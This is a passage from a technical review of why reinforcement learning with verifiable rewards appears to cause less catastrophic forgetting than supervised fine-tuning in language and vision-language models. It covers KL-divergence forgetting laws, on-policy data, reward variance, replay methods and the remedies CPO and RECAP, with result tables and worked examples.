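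In the jigsaw experiment, Zhang and colleagues penalized divergence from a reference model, but long training made the divergence explode. They therefore replaced the reference with the current model every two passes through the data. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer held the model near its original state, yet the model kept nearly all its old abilities. The usual penalty also covers only prompts from the current task, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* points out.

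Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, reach the opposite conclusion about the reference model. They collected wrong maths solutions from the text model Qwen3-8B and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correct only the faulty steps. This gave about 4,000 correct solutions that were still mostly in the model's own words. Even so, ordinary SFT on them steadily reduced the model's ability to follow instructions. A different loss on the same solutions did not:

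$$\ell = -\log\sigma(r), \qquad r = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}, \qquad \sigma(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}.$$

The gradient of this loss is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta(1-\sigma(r))$, so it shrinks as a solution becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. At the start, $r$ is 0 and $1-\sigma(r)$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, $1-\sigma(r)$ falls to 0.27 once the solution's log-probability has risen by 10. After a rise of 100, or only 0.2 per token in a 500-token solution, it is about 0.00005 and training on that solution has practically stopped.

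These results are compatible. Lai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues removed a penalty from training that already used fresh rollouts, while Lin and Han added a restraint to training on a fixed set of answers. A restraint may be useful only when the answers are fixed. Lin and Han's restraint is also hard to tell apart from early stopping, and SFT with a lower learning rate might have preserved instruction following too.

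### Reward variance

Lai and colleagues attribute RLVR's stability to the way rewards scale its updates. They define the forgetting risk of a gradient $g$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(g) = g^{\top} F g,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for the old tasks. It measures how strongly a small change in each direction of the parameters would alter the model's answers to those tasks. Their proposition is that, on average over rollouts,

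$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RLVR}})] \approx \text{Var}[r]\;\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}).$$

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. An RLVR update should therefore carry at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update. Halving the SFT learning rate could give the same reduction, because the risk depends on the square of the gradient.

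The paper describes the mechanism as damping updates on questions where the rewards vary a lot, but its formula implies the opposite, since the risk rises with the variance.

A bigger problem is that the proof doesn't match how GRPO computes the advantage. The proof takes the advantage to be the reward minus its mean, so the average squared advantage is the variance. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance and makes the average 1 for every group with mixed rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give squared advantages of 3, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. Yet GRPO caused about as little forgetting as RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation (−2.3 for GRPO and −2.1 for RLOO on the forgetting measure).

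The proof also assumes that the model's own answers would disturb old tasks about as much as the reference answer does. This rules out the possibility that the model's answers do less harm because of their content.

### Does the model need to learn from wrong answers?

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the use of wrong answers from the source of the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods:

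| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current rollouts | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed set from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives each correct rollout a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0, which amounts to SFT on the model's latest correct answers. SimPO trains on pairs of right and wrong answers and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. 1–0 Reinforce kept old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. On this task, training on answers the model wrote itself protected old abilities. However, SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, so the experiment doesn't test training on a fixed set of the model's own mistakes.

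Chen and colleagues got a similar result with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each rollout's gradient by its raw reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, it too reinforces only right answers. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, both in points, with a negative loss meaning an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
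|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

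Models often learned much less with REINFORCE than with GRPO, and a model that learns little also tends to forget less. But this can't fully explain why REINFORCE preserved old abilities. On Countdown, the number game, Qwen gained slightly more with REINFORCE than with SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, where SFT lowered its performance by 29.2 points. GRPO's advantage estimate seems to help the model learn the new task more than it helps it keep old abilities.

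Both papers present these experiments as evidence against Lai and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the rival explanation as learning from negative examples, but Lai and colleagues base their argument on reward variance. The REINFORCE runs bear on that argument more directly. With raw rewards, the factor in the formula becomes $p$ instead of $p(1-p)$. For a question the model gets right 90% of the time, the factor would be 0.9, compared with 0.09 with a baseline. Forgetting still stayed low on most tasks.

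### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training on rollouts protects old abilities because it leads to solutions close to the starting model. They first trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools, and also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They varied the training settings so that a single poor learning rate wouldn't skew the comparison. For each method, they then drew a curve through the best combinations of new-task and old-task performance.

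As new-task accuracy rose, old-task performance stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in maths, where even small new-task gains came with large losses on old tasks. In chemistry, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same SFT trade-off as the 3-billion-parameter one. At similar new-task accuracy, reinforcement learning also changed the model less internally. On unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, a measure of similarity between the trained and starting models' internal representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

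The range of settings tested only partly addresses the objection that researchers tune SFT badly. The lowest SFT learning rate for the language models was $10^{-5}$, which caused heavy forgetting in the ImageNet experiments on a VLM, while a rate ten times lower caused almost none. The robot runs did go down to $10^{-6}$, and reinforcement learning still had the better curve there.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed a task small enough to run hundreds of times. They adapted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that the model only had to name a digit of the right parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They trained a small network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing pictures. One SFT version labelled every even digit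 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity.

Across all these runs, forgetting followed a single curve when they plotted it against

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96). The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting but lay on the same curve. In the language models the $R^2$ was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy.

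They call this an empirical forgetting law. It predicts forgetting without data from old tasks, but it doesn't explain how a change on one task damages another. The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference, since $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{start})$ had an $R^2$ of 0.93 in the digit task. Measures of how far the weights moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58, as did changes in the network's activations, at 0.52 to 0.55.

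They also examined the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer parameters. In their runs, the unchanged parameters were a result of rounding, because the number format used for training was too imprecise to record very small updates. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed equally well.

If the law is right, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its labels stay close to what the model already does. In the digit task, one can calculate the ideal label distribution, which is the fully accurate one closest to the starting model. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't come from the algorithm itself, at least in a task with ten possible answers.

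### A worked example

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. There are many ways to reach 90% accuracy:

| Model | A | B | C | $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{trained})$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{start})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
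| Reweighted | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Copying a teacher who prefers A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Copying a teacher who prefers B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.55 |

Reweighting takes probability from C and shares it between A and B in their original ratio of three to one. For this model, the divergence from start to trained is

$$0.30\log\frac{0.30}{0.675}+0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.225}+0.60\log\frac{0.60}{0.10}=0.75 \text{ nats}$$

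(a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). No other distribution with 90% accuracy is closer, in either direction. The teacher who prefers B is just as accurate but nearly doubles the distance, because the model has to lower the probability of an answer it already favoured. A teacher who prefers A adds very little distance. How far SFT moves the model therefore depends on whose answers it copies, and the teacher's preference for B may be only an arbitrary style preference of the kind Liang and colleagues studied.

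### What the theorem proves

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) finds the closest solution. The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first discards the wrong rollouts, which leaves the right answers in their current proportions. This is the distribution closest to the current model among all those that are always right. In the second step, the model fits itself to that distribution. Repeating the two steps leads to

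$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where $P^*$ contains every distribution that is always right and $\Pi$ contains those that the model can represent.

The theorem requires a finite set of answers and a reward of 0 or 1. The distributions the model can represent must form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and must include a perfect solution. The model must also fit the target exactly at every step, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Neural networks don't generally form such a family, as the paper acknowledges.

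The exact-fit condition matters even in the worked example. In practice, policy-gradient methods take a small step towards the target and then sample again. If the model has one adjustable score for each answer, very small exact steps lead to probabilities of about 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 at 90% accuracy. A gains probability and B doesn't, because the more likely right answer gets the larger push. The divergence from the starting model to the trained one is 0.78, still far below 1.40, but B would slowly disappear if training continued. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' analysis of RLVR without a KL penalty.

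The theorem and the law also use KL divergence in opposite directions. The theorem minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{start})$, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{trained})$. At perfect accuracy, the example's closest solution is 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The theorem's divergence is 0.92 for this solution, but the law's is infinite, as it is for every solution that gives C no probability. At any fixed accuracy below 100%, the same solution minimises both divergences, so the theorem still supports the general idea.

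### Copying a model trained by reinforcement learning

If the training answers matter more than the algorithm, SFT on answers from an RLVR-trained model should cause less forgetting than SFT on answers from an unrelated source. Zhang and colleagues tested this on VLMs. They had their RLVR-trained model answer the training puzzles again, kept the correct answers (about 65% of the total), and used them to run SFT on the starting model.

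In a second version, they stopped reinforcement learning after one pass through the puzzles instead of ten. At that point, the model still solved fewer than 5% of them. They kept its reasoning but attached the correct solution to each example. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Puzzles solved | Finding objects (RefCOCO) | General questions (MMStar) | Object present (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
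| None | 0 | 90.0 | 62.8 | 86.2 |
| SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 74.1 |
| SFT, answers after full RLVR | 81 | 81.4 | 60.4 | 83.1 |
| SFT, reasoning after one pass of RLVR | 79 | 86.0 | 60.6 | 84.9 |
| RLVR | 75 | 89.4 | 64.4 | 86.0 |

In object finding, the gap between SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning and RLVR was 37 points. Changing the source of the answers closed 29 of those points, and the one-pass version closed nearly 34. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the key factor is the training data, not the weighting of rollouts by reward.

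In the one-pass experiment, most of the reasoning came from attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, yet the model learned the puzzles as well as it did from successful attempts. The reasoning may have helped mainly by surrounding the new answers with familiar text, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account of perplexity and interference.

In text models trained on maths, SFT on the RLVR-trained model's answers almost completely closed the gap with RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 53.4% on new maths problems and 80.0% on instruction following, compared with 49.3% and 80.5% after RLVR itself. After SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, it scored 64.4% on instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities.

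### Why the model's own old answers weren't enough

The starting model can also supply familiar answers, and using it takes fewer resources. In a method they call Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the starting model and used the correct ones for SFT. In theory this should work very well, because keeping only the starting model's correct answers is exactly the reweighting in the worked example, and the oracle in the digit task follows the same principle.

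In practice, Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting. The next table gives the average drop on other tasks, in points, and $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{start}\,\|\,\text{trained})$ on the new task. Ordinary SFT used answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT loss | Self-SFT KL | SFT loss | SFT KL | GRPO loss | GRPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
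| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Self-SFT moved the model much further than GRPO did, even though its data came from the closest possible distribution. A few sampled answers represent that distribution poorly, and training on them repeatedly makes them more likely at the expense of everything else the model might have written. The learning rate for these small models was also high, at $10^{-4}$. Lowering it to $10^{-5}$ reduced the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues later matched GRPO on MMLU with gentler SFT of a larger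 Llama model, so this limit may not be general.

Chen and colleagues tested SFT with refreshed data on two Qwen models, using instruction following and MMLU. When the model generated a new set of correct answers at the start of each pass, it matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. This suggests that training answers need to be updated as the model changes, but not at every step.

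The table also weakens the case for the forgetting law. GRPO has the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as the law predicts. But in four of the six rows, the SFT method with the higher divergence caused less forgetting than the other. Over all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation. The curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models accounted for 71%.

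Pooling the tasks probably lowers the correlation. GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and no loss in the Llama model, while SFT on MMLU had a smaller divergence, 48.4, and a loss of 28.9 points. The same divergence evidently accompanies different amounts of forgetting on different tasks, so the law may predict forgetting better within a task than between tasks. Even within one task, it distinguishes GRPO from SFT more reliably than it ranks two kinds of SFT.

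*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found another exception, using a different measure of how far the outputs had drifted. An SFT run and a run in which the model learned from a teacher's feedback on its own rollouts drifted almost equally (0.01093 and 0.01092). The SFT run kept 83% of old performance, while the other run kept 95%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that forgetting depends on the kind of text used in training as well as the amount of drift.

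### Why fresh answers might help

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh answers with a simplified picture in which all possible answers lie along a line. The ideal model has one peak of probability over good answers to old tasks and another over good answers to the new task. SFT minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{ideal}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which is large if the model gives little probability to some good answers. RLVR with a KL penalty minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{ideal})$, which is large if the model puts much of its probability on bad answers but small even if it covers only one of the peaks.

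This would usually suggest that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting, since it could move the model from the old peak to the new one. That happened in a simulation where the model had only a single peak. By the time the model had learned the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.64 under SFT.

The result reversed when the model began with two peaks, one on the old answers and one away from the new task's answers. The reinforcement learning objective moved the second peak onto the new answers and left the first almost unchanged. SFT took probability from the old peak to cover the new answers, and its overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues consider this case more realistic, because a language model already has many ways of answering.

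The simulated SFT run used a learning rate 15 times that of the reinforcement learning run. At the lower rate, SFT failed to reach the new peak. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was further away, which fits the idea that it works best on tasks the model can already partly do. The jigsaw puzzles fit this idea less well, since the model couldn't solve any of them at first and still forgot little with RLVR.

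*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the two-peak argument. It proves that minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{ideal})$ can preserve the old peak's correct share of probability and limits how far that peak moves. However, the ideal distribution in this proof already includes the old knowledge, whereas the reward in an ordinary RLVR run scores only the new task.

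### Is on-policy data necessary?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, present the strongest challenge to the on-policy explanation. They point out that SFT and RLVR differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to isolate the effect of where the answers come from. They therefore used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Either model can generate the training text while everything else stays the same. They also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence between student and teacher.

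The main students were 1-billion-parameter Llama models, which learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from 8-billion-parameter teachers. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a more detailed comparison on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than those trained on their own at nearly every learning rate.

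The lower learning rate didn't necessarily reduce accuracy on the new task. With $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$ as the loss, accuracy was 71% to 73% at both learning rates and with both sources of text. With $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and this loss worked better on the student's own text. On-policy text also helped students solve harder versions of Countdown, though the benefit didn't reliably last after later RLVR.

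So training on the model's own answers is not always necessary for retention, and it is not sufficient either, since those runs forgot heavily at the higher learning rate. The experiment still differs substantially from the usual comparison of SFT with RLVR. Each teacher came from the same model family as its student, so its text was probably closer to the student's own output than GPT-4o's reasoning was to Qwen2.5-VL's. The teacher also supplied a probability for every possible token, whereas ordinary SFT treats one token as right and all others as wrong.

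In the jigsaw experiment, where the teacher, GPT-4o, was less similar to the student, the source of the text made a large difference at a single learning rate. Repeating the SFT runs on GPT-4o's reasoning and on the RLVR-trained model's answers at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would show whether a lower rate removes the difference in a VLM too, provided that both models still learned to solve the puzzles.

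## Where does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fall short?

RLVR caused little forgetting in the jigsaw and seven-task experiments, but Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that both may have been easy tests. The seven-task datasets were two to seven years older than the model Lai and colleagues trained on them, so its pre-training data may have included similar questions. The jigsaw experiment had only one new task.

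### A sequence of newer tasks

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark from five datasets that appeared between May and October 2025. They looked for tasks on which the starting model scored poorly and assigned high perplexity to the correct answers. The tasks, in training order, were questions about medical images, shortest routes through a grid, geometry problems, three-piece picture puzzles and financial charts. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on these tasks in turn, using SFT, GRPO, GSPO and other algorithms. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token's.

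The first figure in each pair below is the average accuracy on the five tasks, with each task tested right after the model is trained on it. The second is the average accuracy on all five at the end of the sequence. CPO is the remedy the paper proposes.

| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 → 35.3 | 62.8 → 40.3 | 62.6 → 42.6 |
| GRPO | 55.9 → 44.3 | 59.3 → 48.5 | 66.1 → 56.6 |
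| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 → 42.3 | 58.7 → 52.2 | – |
| GSPO | 64.7 → 49.9 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 69.4 → 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 → 53.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 69.2 → 67.5 |

GRPO lost about 10 to 12 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. SFT lost about twice as much, but its training answers contained no reasoning, and answers without reasoning were also the most harmful kind for the larger model in the jigsaw experiment.

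More than half of the drop in accuracy under GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model came from the grid task, where accuracy fell from 46.1% to 15.3%, below the 20.8% measured before any training. A route counts as correct only if every step is right, so a small drop in accuracy per step can cause a large drop in the share of correct routes. If accuracy per step falls from 95% to 85%, success on a ten-step route falls from about 60% to about 20%.

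Lai and colleagues had found almost no forgetting when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on three older tasks. The two experiments differ in learning rate as well as in the age of the data. Luo and colleagues used $5\times10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning, five times the rate in the seven-task experiment.

The models also got worse on eleven general benchmarks. GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 59.5 to 53.1, and SFT to 44.9. On some tests, GRPO lowered scores more than SFT did. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on document questions fell from 68.2% to 43.3% with GRPO, but only to 66.1% with SFT.

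### Why the usual KL penalty gives limited protection

GRPO's KL penalty limits how far the model drifts on prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong set of prompts, because forgetting is a change in the model's answers to earlier tasks. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the model right after it has learned an old task, $\pi$ the current model, and $\eta_{\text{old}}$ the average reward on the old task. They prove that

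$$\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

Here $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens. $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token from the old model to the current one, measured on the old task's prompts and on text the old model would generate.

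The proof has three steps. First, the change in average reward can't exceed $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers. Third, that divergence equals $H$ times the average divergence per token.

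With a reward of 0 or 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and an average divergence of 0.0001, the bound limits the change in accuracy to at most 10 points. At a divergence of 0.01 the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. The bound therefore guarantees that a model forgets little if its outputs on old prompts have barely changed. It doesn't predict how much a model will forget after larger changes, because a model can change its wording a great deal and still answer correctly.

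Luo and colleagues' results are more favorable to the ordinary penalty than their conclusion, which is that it limits learning without reliably helping retention. The penalty cut the average loss from 10.9 points to 6.5 in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the smallest one. But the models also learned less, and final accuracy rose by 3.7 points in the first and fell by 2.0 in the second.

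### Holding the important parameters in place

The remedy, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit drift on old tasks without storing any old data. Close to the old parameters $\tilde\theta$, the divergence in the bound is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

where $F_k$, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the old answers are to parameter $k$. (This version ignores interactions between parameters.) Estimating $F_k$ requires old prompts, so CPO uses a substitute, the distance that each parameter moved while the model was learning the old task. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by the same derivatives whose squares make up $F_k$, so sensitive parameters should tend to move further.

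After each task, CPO takes the 2.5% of parameters that moved most in each weight matrix (10% in the smallest model) and adds them to a protected set $S$. During the next task it penalises any movement of those parameters:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|.$$

The absolute-value penalty keeps most protected parameters almost exactly where they were, while a squared penalty lets many of them drift slightly. In the 4-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 67.3% with CPO, 57.4% with a squared penalty, 56.2% when the protected parameters were random, and 55.9% with GSPO alone. The comparison with random parameters supports the method better than the theory does. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates and so weakens the link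 between the size of a parameter's gradient and how far it moves.

CPO reduced the average loss to about 2 points in the two larger models, but the smallest model still lost 11.5 points. This was about the same as with GRPO and somewhat less than with GSPO, the algorithm CPO builds on.

CPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on the general benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.3, but its score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. Some of the gains may come from better formatting. Before CPO, the model scored only 65.0% on DocVQA, the document test, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 94.4% on it in the jigsaw experiment, so the prompt or the scoring probably lowered the starting scores.

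### What reasoning training can cost

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that several publicly released VLMs trained to reason did worse than their starting models on tests of perception and robustness. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers had also rewarded abilities outside maths and reasoning, was an exception.

Some of the released models had gone through complicated training, so their results don't isolate the effect of RLVR. Phan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves for 500 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty on questions covering maths, charts and natural images. The last row shows RECAP, their remedy.

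| Model | Finding objects (LISA) | Reading text (OCRBench v2) | MathVista | MathVerse | Photos by blind people (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, start | 65.1 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 26.3 | 50.8 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 63.1 | 40.2 | 63.9 | 29.9 | 47.6 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 47.3 | 24.6 | 61.8 | 23.3 | 53.1 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 42.7 | 28.3 | 59.1 | 19.3 | 52.9 |
| GRPO on reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 65.5 | 40.7 | 62.5 |
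| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 65.6 | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 66.7 | 40.8 | 62.0 |

In the controlled run, scores fell by 7.6 points for finding objects and by one point for reading text, while the other seven of the nine benchmarks improved. The losses in Vision-R1 and OpenVLThinker were much broader, but format failures may explain part of them, since Vision-R1 scored 0 on a test about diagrams. The paper also reports that reasoning models become less faithful, but none of these benchmarks measures faithfulness directly.

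RECAP mixes general data into the reasoning training. It uses object-finding questions, which a program can score by IoU, and text-reading examples, which it trains with the ordinary SFT loss. It also adjusts the weight of each objective during training. For objective $k$, let $\tilde\mu_k$ be the average loss over the previous ten steps, $\mu_k$ the average over the latest ten, and $\sigma_k$ a measure of how much the loss fluctuated over all twenty. With $K$ objectives, the weight is

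$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}.$$

RECAP gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or unstable, and less to those that have settled, such as the format reward. At the default $T = 5$, the adjustment is small. If two objectives have stopped improving and their fluctuation terms are 0.3 and 0, the first gets only 6% more weight than the second. RECAP's lead of nearly 5 points over equal-weight replay on MathVerse is therefore surprising, and repeated runs would show whether it is reliable.

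Replay restored object finding, but the replayed data included more than 300,000 object-finding examples. The result shows that practice maintains a skill the developers thought to include, but it is weaker evidence about skills they left out.

### Forgetting within a single training run

A model can also forget during RLVR when the dataset never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied this in text models. They measured accuracy on each question at regular intervals. If $m(q,t)$ is the accuracy on question $q$ at time $t$, and $m^*(q,t)$ is the best accuracy so far, then

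$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t)-m(q,0)], \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t)-m(q,t)].$$

The overall improvement is the gain minus the loss. If accuracy on a question rises from 20% to 90% and then falls to 60%, the gain is 70 points and the loss is 30, but an ordinary accuracy curve shows only an improvement of 40.

The next table shows results on held-out questions. The replay runs added a small SFT term on correct answers the model had written earlier in training, prioritizing questions it rarely solved. The last column is the share of questions the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

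| Task and starting model | Training | Gain | Loss | Final accuracy | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
| | with replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | RLVR | 45.8 | 9.1 | 60.5 | 69.8 |
| | with replay | 42.4 | 6.6 | 59.6 | 77.9 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | RLVR | 92.6 | 5.7 | 93.4 | 98.0 |
| | with replay | 92.6 | 2.4 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
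| Cryptarithms, Qwen2.5-3B | RLVR | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| | with replay | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

In the maths run, the model trained with RLVR lost more than half of what it had gained. Shen and colleagues report that substantial losses can occur even on the training questions. The measured losses may be somewhat too large, because they are calculated from the best of several noisy measurements, which tends to overstate true accuracy, so even a model that forgot nothing would appear to have lost a little.

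Shen and colleagues attribute the forgetting to changes in what the model effectively trains on. Developers draw questions at random throughout training, but the model learns nothing from a question when its rollouts are all right or all wrong, and the rollouts change as the model does. To isolate this effect, they saved the better-than-average answers from RLVR runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. For Llama on coding, the loss was 12.4 points, against 4.3 with shuffling. Both runs used the same answers and settings, so the order alone caused the difference.

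The learning rate also matters. In maths, ordinary RLVR collapsed at rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-6}$, while runs with replay stayed stable. Luo and colleagues used a rate between these two, which may have contributed to the forgetting in their VLMs.

### Losing track of the image during an answer

Some papers use "visual forgetting" for a different problem. As a VLM writes a long answer, it may attend less and less to the image and rely more on its own text. No parameters change, so the effect doesn't carry over to the next question. *Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of attention on visual tokens early in an answer minus the share late in the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell over the course of an answer even before any reinforcement learning, so RLVR isn't the original cause.

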